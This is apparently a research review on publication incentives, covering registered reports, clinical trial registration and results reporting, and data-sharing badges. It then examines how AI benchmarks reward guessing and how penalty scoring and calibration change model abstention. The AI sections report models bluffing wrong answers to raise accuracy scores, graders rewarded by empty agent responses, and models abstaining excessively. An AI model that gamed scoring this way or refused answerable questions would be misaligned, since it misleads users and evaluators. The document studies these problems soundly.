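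An optional format that guarantees publication also appeals least to the researchers whose behaviour it was meant to change, because they gain least from the guarantee. Suppose journals accept 80% of papers with positive results and 50% of those with null results, as in the counselling psychology figures from 1986. A researcher who expects a positive result 44% of the time, the rate in psychology's registered reports, has a 63% chance of acceptance by the ordinary route, so a guarantee would add 37 percentage points. A researcher who expects a positive result 96% of the time already has a 79% chance, so a guarantee would add only 21 points. If she reaches 96% by trying several analyses, she would also have to stop doing that to use the format.

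The promise doesn't bind hiring and promotion committees, so a junior researcher who switches alone may compete for jobs against people with more striking results. A few institutions have started to reward registered reports. The UK's 2021 Research Excellence Framework, which helps decide how much public money each university receives, named them as a sign of rigour. The Templeton World Charity Foundation requires them for some of its grants.

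Nobody has measured how much each of these obstacles matters. Armstrong and Rothman (2025), in *Limited Evidence on Current Uptake of Registered Reports*, searched for research on uptake in psychology and found little.

### How trial registration became compulsory

Medicine started earlier because governments and journals could impose rules on clinical trials. Researchers register a trial by entering its design in a public database. The design includes the primary outcome, the main measure they will use to judge the treatment. A 1997 US law required registration for trials of treatments for serious diseases and led to the launch of the database ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000.

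The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors then created a stronger incentive in 2005 by making advance registration a condition of publication (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016, *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*). A team that ignored the rule risked being shut out of the committee's journals, however impressive its results.

In 2007 Congress extended the legal duties on clinical trials. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, teams must register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post a summary of the results within 12 months of the trial's primary completion date, roughly when they finish measuring the primary outcome. The detailed regulations took effect only in January 2017. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*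 notes that most of the 500,000 studies in the database by July 2024 fell outside the law, including early safety trials and tests of behavioural treatments.

Most teams now register their trials. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* examined 362 randomized trials published in journals on digestive and liver diseases from 2017 to 2021, and found that teams had registered 86% of them. A fifth of those registrations were late, so 69% of all the trials were registered in advance. By comparison, authors preregistered 6.1% of the PLOS One articles in Soper and colleagues' data and 10% of the sports-science articles that Bennett and colleagues examined. The gap is very large, although the comparison exaggerates the effect of the rules because many of those articles reported research that nobody would expect to preregister.

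### Did registration change the results?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart disease trials of drugs and dietary supplements. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency, funded all of them, and each cost more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. None of the earlier teams had registered their trials before publication, while all of the later teams had.

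Registration could have this effect by stopping teams from choosing their main outcome after seeing the data. Seven of the 30 earlier papers didn't name a primary outcome. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved some other measure of heart health. If those teams could have presented that measure as the main result, about half of the later trials could have looked successful, close to the earlier rate. Unpublished studies are an unlikely explanation, because researchers publish nearly all NHLBI trials of this size.

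Kaplan and Irvin warn that they can't tell from their data whether registration caused the change. Every trial in the later group was registered and none in the earlier group was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything. The NHLBI also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin doubt the later drugs were simply worse, because regulators had already approved all of them based on earlier trials.

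Another problem is that they counted a trial as registered if the team had registered it before publication, even if the trial had already begun. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so registration can't have shaped their original designs, though the teams could still have committed to their outcomes before seeing the results.

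The outcomes that trials measured also changed. By a rough count from the same list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used an intermediate measure, such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. A drug can improve these measures without preventing heart attacks. But this change doesn't explain most of the fall in trials showing a benefit. Among trials judged by events such as heart attacks and deaths, 7 of the 14 earlier ones showed a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

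Acupuncture trials show no such pattern. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* compared 169 trials that named a primary outcome. That outcome was significant in 53% of the registered trials and 56% of the unregistered ones. With samples this small, the true rate could be almost 20 points lower in registered trials, but a fall like the one in heart trials would have been obvious. Trials registered in advance had significant results slightly more often than the rest (58% against 51%). So registration alone doesn't reliably reduce the share of positive results, and the change in heart trials was probably due partly to the NHLBI's closer supervision or to better ordinary care.

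### Switched outcomes and missing results

*A manifesto for reproducible science* reports that the COMPare project checked published trials against their registry entries and found that 13% had reported their outcomes exactly as registered. Most of the papers left out registered outcomes and added new ones. Some of the changes may have been harmless, but readers who trusted the registration would not have known about them. Franco and colleagues found a similar problem in the TESS survey experiments, where about 70% of published reports omitted at least one outcome the researchers had measured. The omitted outcomes were much more likely to be negative than the reported ones.

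The duty to post results has had more effect, though many teams still ignore it. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, which covers one class of diabetes drugs, found results in the database for 110 of the 124 trials covered by the US law (89%), but for only 177 of the 687 completed trials outside it (26%). Part of this difference is probably due to who ran the trials. Industry-funded trials had results posted four times as often as other trials (46% against 11%), and companies may have run more of the trials that the law covers.

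The record across medicine is worse. *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols* reports that only about half of the trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health between 2019 and 2022 had results posted on time. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, found that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by it had no results in the database. FDA (2026) reports sending reminders about more than 3,000 trials to over 2,200 companies and researchers on 30 March. *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov*, from the law firm King & Spalding, notes that the agency didn't say which years it had examined, so it is unclear whether reporting is getting better or worse.

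The threatened penalties are large. According to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, another law firm's briefing, the FDA can fine a team up to $10,000, and another $10,000 for each day the violation continues beyond 30 days after a formal notice. A team that held out for another year could owe about $3.65 million. But between 2013 and April 2026 the agency sent 232 preliminary notices and 8 formal ones, and never imposed a fine. Its *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement list still showed none in July.

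Campaigners petitioned the FDA to start fining offenders. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency refused, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish its preliminary notices. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website run by the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford, had already begun naming overdue trials and ranking the organisations responsible. In October 2026 the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

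Roughly 70% of the covered trials have results in the database even though the FDA has never fined anyone. Many organisations probably obey because the law is clear and they dislike the risk. Drug companies have another reason to obey because they must certify that they have met the reporting rules when they apply to sell a product. University researchers seldom make such applications, which may be one reason trials without industry funding so often lack results.

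### A badge instead of a rule

Some journals have tried small rewards instead of rules. In 2014 Psychological Science began printing a badge on articles whose authors had made their data public. *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* (Kidwell et al., 2016) found that the share of the journal's articles reporting open data rose from under 3% before the badges to 39% in the first half of 2015. The share stayed low in comparison journals without badges.

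Such a large and sudden rise is hard to dismiss, but the journal introduced other transparency policies at about the same time, and the badges may also have attracted authors who already shared their data. A randomized trial avoids both problems. Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett (2020) ran one at the medical journal BMJ Open, offering badges to a random half of the authors, and found no noticeable effect. The odds of sharing data were 0.9 times as high in the badge group, with a margin of error from 0.1 to 9. Hardly anyone in either group shared data, so the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. It suggests that badges do little where sharing is rare and authors have strong reasons against it, such as patients' privacy.

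PLOS One combined a rule with a small reward. Since 2014 it has required every author to share data and state where readers can find it. The publisher prefers public repositories but also lets authors attach the data to the article. In 2022 it added an "Accessible Data" icon to encourage good practice. Soper and colleagues report that the share of papers with data in a repository rose from 18.4% in 2018 to 28.5% in 2025, while the share with data attached to the article fell from 63.9% to 51.2%. They describe the growth as steady, so there is little sign that the icon caused a jump. The rule seems to have made some form of sharing normal, and authors then moved slowly towards repositories.

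### Why some practices spread

Trial registration spread because journal editors could withhold publication, which researchers badly wanted, and could check compliance in a minute by looking up a registration number. The rule applied to everyone who wanted to publish in those journals, so a team that registered was not at a disadvantage to rivals that hadn't.

Compliance is lower where either the check or the penalty is missing. An editor could refuse a paper that switches outcomes, but finding the switch means comparing the paper with the registry line by line, which few editors do. Anyone can see whether a trial's results are overdue, but the FDA has never fined a team for it, and by then the researchers may already have published their paper. Neither a check nor a penalty pushes authors towards registered reports, because a researcher who prefers an ordinary article can nearly always submit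 one, often to the same journal.

Journals shouldn't necessarily make registered reports compulsory. Registering a trial means filling in a form, whereas a registered report can delay a study by months and is poorly suited to exploratory research. Some supporters want to start with clinical trials, whose teams already have to write detailed plans for funders and ethics committees. Medical journals could also make better use of the registrations they already require by comparing each paper with its registry entry before accepting it.

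## How do AI benchmarks reward guessing, and what scoring would change that?

Most AI benchmarks attach no conditions to how a model earns its score, whereas medical journals could make trial registration a condition of publication. Deducting points for wrong answers would reward a model for abstaining when it is probably wrong. Choosing the size of the deduction is difficult, and a large one can put a model that answers almost nothing at the top of the ranking.

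### Why guessing never loses

Under accuracy scoring, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so abstaining never does better on average than guessing. Kalai and colleagues proved that this holds whatever a model believes about the answer, and that guessing is strictly better whenever the model gives some answer a nonzero chance of being right. Ravikumar (2026) points out in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that a model that knows nothing averages 0.25 points a question on a four-option test by picking at random.

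Better models and web search reduce the number of questions on which a model has to guess, but they don't change the incentive to guess on the questions that remain. Some of those have answers nobody could find, such as the birthday of a person who never made it public. The incentive disappears only where the answer key counts a non-answer as correct. For example, one test of social bias describes a Christian and a Muslim running from an explosion and asks which probably planted the bomb, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

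### What popular benchmarks give credit for

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that featured on four leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from dozens of fields. They also included SWE-bench, in which models fix problems in real software. SWE-bench runs tests on the model's code, so a model scores zero whether it submits a faulty fix or admits it can't find one.

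The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets a 3 or 4, and a fair reply with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. Language-model graders can also reward bluffing because they sometimes mark long, wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

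Kalai and colleagues' survey was small, and they chose what to include. One of the four leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. Another, HELM, summarises a collection of hundreds of evaluations, some of which accept "I don't know". But the ten benchmarks were prominent enough that Google and OpenAI both reported results on several of them when they released models. Ravikumar found the same scoring in MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, four older benchmarks that developers have used heavily.

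### Two models on the same questions

Tests of two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, show how accuracy scores can mislead. Kalai and colleagues gave both models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark, once without mentioning the scoring and once with an instruction to always answer.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
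| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to always answer | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to always answer | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini led on accuracy by 4.6 percentage points but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the models chose to answer, GPT-5-mini was right 43% of the time and o4-mini 21%. Once both had to answer every question, GPT-5-mini moved slightly ahead. So o4-mini had led because it guessed more, and readers of an accuracy ranking would have mistaken this for knowledge. Kalai and colleagues had earlier published results from OpenAI's own tests with the same pattern, in which o4-mini was slightly more accurate (24% against 22%) but made far more errors (75% against 26%).

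GPT-5-mini had also been fairly good at choosing which questions to decline. The instruction made it answer about 62 more questions in every 100, but it got only about 6 more right. If its other answers stayed the same, roughly 9% of the extra ones were right.

Three of the four authors have worked for OpenAI, and the comparison favors the company's newer model. The comparison also slightly complicates their argument, because OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its caution lowered its accuracy score.

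### How scores shape the next model

In the *Nature* experiment by Kalai and colleagues, a simple technique that reduced errors in four leading models also reduced their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

A benchmark can also be used for training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the reward is for the correct final number in a maths problem, declining to answer never earns a reward, so the model learns to always give a number.

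Ravikumar cites an experiment in which this kind of training seemed to have effects well beyond mathematics. Yin and colleagues trained models on GSM8K, a set of maths problems that involve no software tools, then tested them on requests for which no suitable tool was available. The training made the models more likely to call a tool anyway. Ravikumar concludes that a habit of always answering had spread to a new task. That is plausible, but Yin and colleagues also found that the training had disrupted the models' internal representations of which tools were reliable, and this disruption alone might have caused the errors.

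Training models on human ratings adds to this pressure. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Designing for Doubt* that raters tend to prefer confident replies to hedged ones. Changing how benchmarks are scored wouldn't correct that. But developers can train models to admit doubt without waiting for leaderboards to change, as OpenAI did with GPT-5-mini. Ravikumar accepts this, but conjectures that such training works mainly when a model's own confidence is already low, and does much less when the model is confident but wrong.

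Some errors begin in the first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues prove that generating only valid statements is harder than telling valid statements from invalid ones. Under their assumptions, a model that has completed only the first stage makes errors at least about twice as often as it would misclassify statements. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can still prevent these errors by teaching the model to abstain.

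### How large a penalty?

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points. A model with probability p of being right can expect this score from answering:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

Abstaining still scores 0, so answering is better when p is greater than (1 − p) × L. Rearranging gives the confidence threshold, t:

p > L / (1 + L) = t

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. The penalty L for a chosen threshold t is L = t / (1 − t). (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970 for recognition systems that could reject an unclear input instead of classifying it.

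A benchmark can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a third version, in which a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong answer loses t and an abstention scores 0, so the expected score from answering is p − t. For any given threshold, all three versions rank models in the same order.

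On a hypothetical test of 100 questions, Model A answers all of them and gets 50 right. Model B answers 60, gets 45 right and abstains on the other 40.

| Penalty (L) | Threshold (t) | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50 | 45 |
| 1/7 | 12.5% | 42.9 | 42.9 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | 75% | −100 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −400 | −90 |

A scores 50 − 50L and B scores 45 − 15L, so A leads on accuracy, but B leads once the penalty L exceeds 1/7. To see why the tipping point is so low, suppose the two models know the same things and A guesses on the 40 questions B declines. A's guesses add 5 right answers and 35 wrong ones, so each has a 12.5% chance of being right. With a penalty of 1/7, the threshold for answering is exactly 12.5%, so these guesses break even on average.

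B can be overconfident too. It is right on 75% of the questions it answers, so at a penalty of 3 it scores zero, the same as a model that answers nothing. At a penalty of 9 it would score higher by abstaining on everything, and perhaps higher still by answering only the few questions it is most confident about.

On SimpleQA, an even smaller penalty is enough for GPT-5-mini to overtake o4-mini, anything above about 0.08 points per wrong answer. But at a penalty of 1 point, both models score below zero, with GPT-5-mini at −4.8 per 100 questions and o4-mini at −56.2.

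### Telling the model the rules

Researchers have deducted points for wrong answers before, but usually after the test and without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, where each question includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the question would include those values and an instruction to abstain if the model is less than 50% likely to be right. If wrong answers carry no penalty, it would include an instruction to make a best guess.

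If a benchmark hides its penalty for wrong answers, the model has to guess when to abstain. A model that is 60% sure of an answer should give it when the penalty is 1 and abstain when the penalty is 3. A developer whose model loses under a hidden penalty could fairly object that the operator's choice of penalty was arbitrary. If the question states the penalty, one model can be the best at every setting. Kalai and colleagues call the ability to adjust to the stated penalty behavioral calibration. An evaluator can check for it by repeating the same questions with different penalties and comparing how many right and wrong answers the model gives at each.

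"Why Language Models Hallucinate" recommends that benchmark operators add instructions stating the penalty for wrong answers to tests that developers already care about, such as SWE-bench. It contrasts hallucination with overuse of the word "Certainly". If models open too many replies with that word, one new test can fix the problem, because dropping it barely affects their scores on other tests. Abstaining lowers a model's score on every accuracy benchmark, so a developer who trains a model to do well on one new hallucination test gets worse results on all the others. Like journals for null results, a separate hallucination test changes little if the main rewards stay the same.

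An open rubric can give a model a reason to abstain, but the model still has to act on it. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), the model needs an acceptable way to abstain and a usable estimate of its own chance of being right, and it has to compare that estimate with the stated threshold. A rubric can't supply the estimate. If a model estimates its chance of being right at 95% when the true figure is 40%, it will keep answering at a threshold of 90%, however clearly the question explains the penalty.

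### Scoring stated confidence

A benchmark could instead ask for an answer along with the probability, q, that it is right. The Brier score is the squared difference between q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is p, the expected Brier score is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q²

The expected score is smallest when q equals p, so a model does best by reporting its true confidence. A model that is 60% likely to be right can expect a score of 0.24 if it reports 60% and 0.36 if it reports 95%. The logarithmic score also rewards reporting true confidence, but it punishes confident errors more. It is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened, so a model that gives 100% to a wrong answer scores minus infinity.

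Stated probabilities measure calibration more directly than abstentions do, because an abstention shows only that the model's confidence fell below one threshold. But the two methods are closely related. Moon notes that scores for stated probabilities, such as the Brier score, are mixtures of threshold scores. To check this for the Brier score, suppose a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and a model answers whenever its stated probability q is above t. Averaged over every threshold t from 0 to 1, the model's score is q − q²/2 if the answer is right and −q²/2 if it is wrong. Twice that average equals 1 minus the Brier score for a right answer and 0 minus the Brier score for a wrong one.

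A model's stated probability effectively determines whether it would answer or say "I don't know" at every confidence threshold, so evaluators don't have to choose one. But taking a simple average of the scores across thresholds is also a choice, because it weights low and high thresholds equally.

The point for a correct answer matters because the Brier score alone doesn't reward knowledge enough. Ravikumar compares a model that is right 70% of the time but always gives 95% confidence with one that is right 50% of the time and always gives 50%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are about 0.27 and 0.25, so the less accurate model scores better. Subtracting each Brier score from the model's accuracy reverses the order, giving 0.43 and 0.25.

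Calibration error, which measures only the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, is easier to game. Humanity's Last Exam reports it alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could invent every answer, give each 0% confidence and have no calibration error. A user who ignored those 0% ratings would still get false answers. Ravikumar adds that calibration error depends on how the analyst groups answers into confidence bands, and that a model will look better calibrated if it answers only when it is sure.

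Stating probabilities can also sound odd in conversation. Kalai and colleagues give the example "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th", which is honest but useless. For a long report or a computer program, it isn't obvious what the probability should refer to.

### What exams can teach

Human exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and, in the United States, the AMC mathematics contests and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE tests. The old SAT deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options, so blind guessing averaged zero (1/5 − (4/5 × 1/4) = 0). In the formula above, a penalty of 1/4 gives a threshold of 20%, so a student who could rule out even one option should have guessed.

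A cautious student who left such questions blank would score lower on average than an equally knowledgeable one who guessed, so scores depended partly on willingness to take a risk. The College Board, which runs the SAT, dropped its penalty for wrong answers in the 2016 redesign, saying it wanted to encourage students to give their best answer to every question.

The same problem could affect AI tests, because two models with equal knowledge may abstain at different rates. This is a flaw in an exam meant to measure knowledge, but if users will act on a chatbot's answers, an evaluator also wants to measure whether it abstains when it is likely to be wrong. It would still be a flaw if a model abstained because of the wording of the instructions rather than uncertainty. Also testing the same model without a penalty for wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini, helps separate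 its knowledge from how readily it answers.

### Who sets the penalty, and can a model abstain too much?

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. Kalai and colleagues observe that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's weight limit. Ravikumar rescored published SimpleQA results for eight older models to show how much the choice of penalty matters. The table shows four of those models.

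| Model | Correct | Wrong | Rank by accuracy | Rank at L = 1 | Rank at L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 7 | 4 | 1 |

The choice of penalty can largely determine which model wins. At a penalty of 2, the winning model got fewer than 6% of the questions right and declined to answer three quarters of them. All eight models scored below zero at both penalties, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them. The models took the test without knowing about any penalty, so these rankings don't show how they would have behaved if they had known the scoring rule.

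Ravikumar proposes publishing scores for a range of penalties, so that a company building a medical product could look at the scores under high penalties and a company building a writing tool at those under low ones. Kalai and colleagues argue that with an open rubric, the choice of penalty needs little justification and could even be random, because every model is told the rules. Both suggestions make the comparison fairer, but a leaderboard still has to rank models by a single score.

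High penalties also magnify the effect of mistakes in the answer key. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. If each error caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect model would score about 94 out of 100 under accuracy scoring, but only 35 at a penalty of 9.

Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. Someone who asks about the dose of a medicine expects the model to realise, without being told, that a mistake could be serious. An open rubric, which states the penalty for errors, can't test whether the model would realise this unprompted. Tests could instead use unstated penalties suited to each question, but somebody would have to decide how harmful each error is. Sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstained also leaves no category for useful hedges such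 as "probably 1912, but check".

A model can also respond to penalties by abstaining too much. Moon cites one study in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%, and another that found reinforcement learning can produce a model that always abstains when abstaining is an option. Penalty scoring offers some protection, because a model that answers nothing scores zero and ranks below any model that is right more often than the threshold on the questions it attempts. But few models may be that accurate when the threshold is high, so a leaderboard should also show how often each one abstains.

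Ravikumar also wants abstention rates broken down by language and user group. If a model declines more medical questions in Swahili than in English, its Swahili answers may be less reliable, or it may be declining questions it could have answered correctly. Comparing its accuracy on attempted questions of similar difficulty in each language would help distinguish the two. If its Swahili answers are more accurate, it is probably declining too many questions in Swahili.

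### When the honest answer is a question

AI agents, which carry out tasks using software, face the same incentive to guess when they need more information. Suppose a user tells a payroll agent to "give Sarah a bonus" but doesn't say which Sarah or how much. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that the agent should stop and ask, but that most agent benchmarks give no credit for asking.

AgentBench scores database tasks by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one, so an agent that guessed the right record gets the same score as one that checked first. WebArena limits the number of steps an agent can take on a website, so an agent that pauses to verify something may run out of steps and score zero. GAIA scores only the final answer.

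If there are two Sarahs and the amount is clear, guessing completes the task half the time and earns 0.5 points on average. Asking earns nothing if the benchmark provides nobody to reply. The calculation is the same as for a factual question, but the possible damage varies far more. A chatbot's user can notice a false answer and discard it, whereas an agent may have already sent the payment. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a finding by Kapoor and colleagues that graders for web agents gave zero both to an agent that abstained and to one that leaked a user's credit card details. L therefore needs a different value for a spelling mistake on a form than for a leaked card number.

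When a task lacks information, adding a simulated user to the benchmark may be a simpler remedy than penalties. An agent that asked this user which Sarah was meant would usually finish the task, so its expected score would be close to 1, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The step limit would have to leave room for the question. A simulated user wouldn't help when the agent lacks permission to act and should stop.

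Benchmark designers would also need to record in advance which tasks call for a pause, because otherwise an agent could raise its score by asking about everything or doing nothing. The benchmark τ-bench has already rewarded doing nothing by accident. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38% on it, more than GPT-4o. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian suggest labelling tasks in which the agent lacks a required detail, can't confirm that an earlier step worked, or doesn't have approval for a serious action. With those labels, a benchmark could count how often an agent failed to pause when it should have and how often it paused unnecessarily.

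## Do models withhold doubtful answers when the scoring changes?

Models usually abstain more when a prompt gives them a reason to, but seldom as much as a high penalty for errors would justify. Rewarding abstention during training has a much larger effect. However, the trained model also withholds some correct answers, and its caution carries over only partly to new kinds of questions.

### Four models and a second opinion

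Kalai and colleagues tested which scoring rules would favour a simple way of reducing false answers. In February 2026 they put the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer; otherwise, the user gets "I don't know". The method relies on a model giving the same answer twice when it has learned the fact and different answers when it makes one up.

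They ran the test without mentioning the scoring, then repeated it with a rule added to every question. The rule offered partial credit for abstaining. The credit was set to create the same incentive as a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer. The table shows the average score per question for penalties of 0 and 1, first without the method and then with it.

| Model | Scoring not stated, L = 0 | Scoring not stated, L = 1 | Scoring stated, L = 0 | Scoring stated, L = 1 |
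|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the questions didn't mention the scoring, the method lowered accuracy (the score at a penalty of L = 0) for all four models, but it removed many more wrong answers than right ones. The share of wrong answers is the score at L = 0 minus the score at L = 1. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, while its correct answers fell from 71% to 61%. GPT-5 lost about 7 correct answers per 100 questions and avoided about 30 wrong ones.

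When the questions stated the scoring, the method raised the score at every penalty. But at a penalty of 0 the method worked differently, with the model picking the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, and this raised accuracy by only one or two points. Stating the scoring ended the conflict between abstaining and accuracy because the method used the rule to determine when to stop abstaining.

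### What does stating the rule add?

A penalty of 1 favoured the method for all four models even when the questions didn't mention the penalty. A benchmark operator could therefore reward this kind of caution just by deducting points afterwards.

Stating the rule also changes how the models answer without the method. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score without the method rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the questions included the rule, slightly above the 0.21 it reached with the method when the rule was hidden. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18, but Gemini 3 Pro's rose only from 0.43 to 0.46. With the rule stated, the method raised some models' scores by less, and its gain for Grok 4 fell from 0.19 to 0.04.

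A stated rule can also make a cautious model answer more questions. Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer about a third of the questions when they didn't mention the scoring. Telling it to make its best guess raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%. The other three models, which already answered nearly everything, barely changed.

The models abstained too little when the penalty for errors was high. With one exception, they abstained more as the penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by always abstaining. A score below zero at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

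The experiment shows which method a scoring rule would favour, but not whether developers would adopt it. The method needs three calls to the model for each question instead of one, and Kalai and colleagues did not adjust the scores for the extra calls. The method would still lower a model's scores on ordinary accuracy benchmarks.

### Penalties and rewards in the prompt

Other tests have found much weaker responses to a stated penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment with 11 leading models on GSM8K, GPQA and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The prompts allowed the models to abstain and set the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models almost never abstained at any penalty, and the share of wrong answers hardly changed.

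The type of question may explain why these models responded less to the scoring change than those in the *Nature* experiment. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and models may detect a missing fact more easily than a mistake in their own reasoning. The wording of the incentive may also matter, even when the threshold is the same. Kalai and colleagues offered credit for abstaining, while the prompts in *Honesty over Accuracy* stated a penalty for errors.

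Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, found that raising the reward for abstaining reduced GPT-5 mini's error rate much more than raising the penalty for wrong answers. They told the model that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and an abstention earned 0.4. About 42% of the answers it gave were wrong. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 barely changed that share, but raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 cut it to 28.5%.

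GPT-5 mini did not maximize its score in either case. With a penalty of 100, it should have answered only when it was more than 99.4% sure. With a reward of 40 for abstaining, it should never have answered, because a correct answer earned only 1 point. It still gave about two thirds of the answers it would have got right. It seems to have responded to a general encouragement to be careful, without calculating when to answer. However, Kalai and colleagues compared the penalty and reward wordings in a small side test and saw similar results, so benchmark operators can't yet assume that rewards work better.

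Besides announcing points, the full I-CALM prompt asks the model for its confidence and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Zong and colleagues tested it on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about little-known subjects. Whenever a model abstained, they asked for its best guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini.

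| Prompt | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Potential errors withheld | Potential correct answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53% | 5% | 99% |
| Told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% |
| Full I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% |

Zong and colleagues consider the simple "I don't know" instruction too cautious because it suppressed more than half of the correct answers. But under the points system in their own I-CALM prompt, the simple instruction would have averaged about 0.45 points per question, compared with 0.34 for the I-CALM prompt and 0.40 for always abstaining. Because abstaining earns 0.4 points, answering raises the expected score only above 70% confidence, and only about 64% of the answers under the I-CALM prompt were right.

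However, the I-CALM prompt worked more reliably across models. With the simple instruction, Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, answered only 0.2% of the questions. With the I-CALM prompt it answered 45%, and 52% of those answers were wrong, down from 68% when it was given only the question. For Llama and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, adding the five principles helped more than adding the reward for abstaining. So a model may respond more to a plain instruction to be honest than to a points system.

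### Knowing a doubt and acting on it

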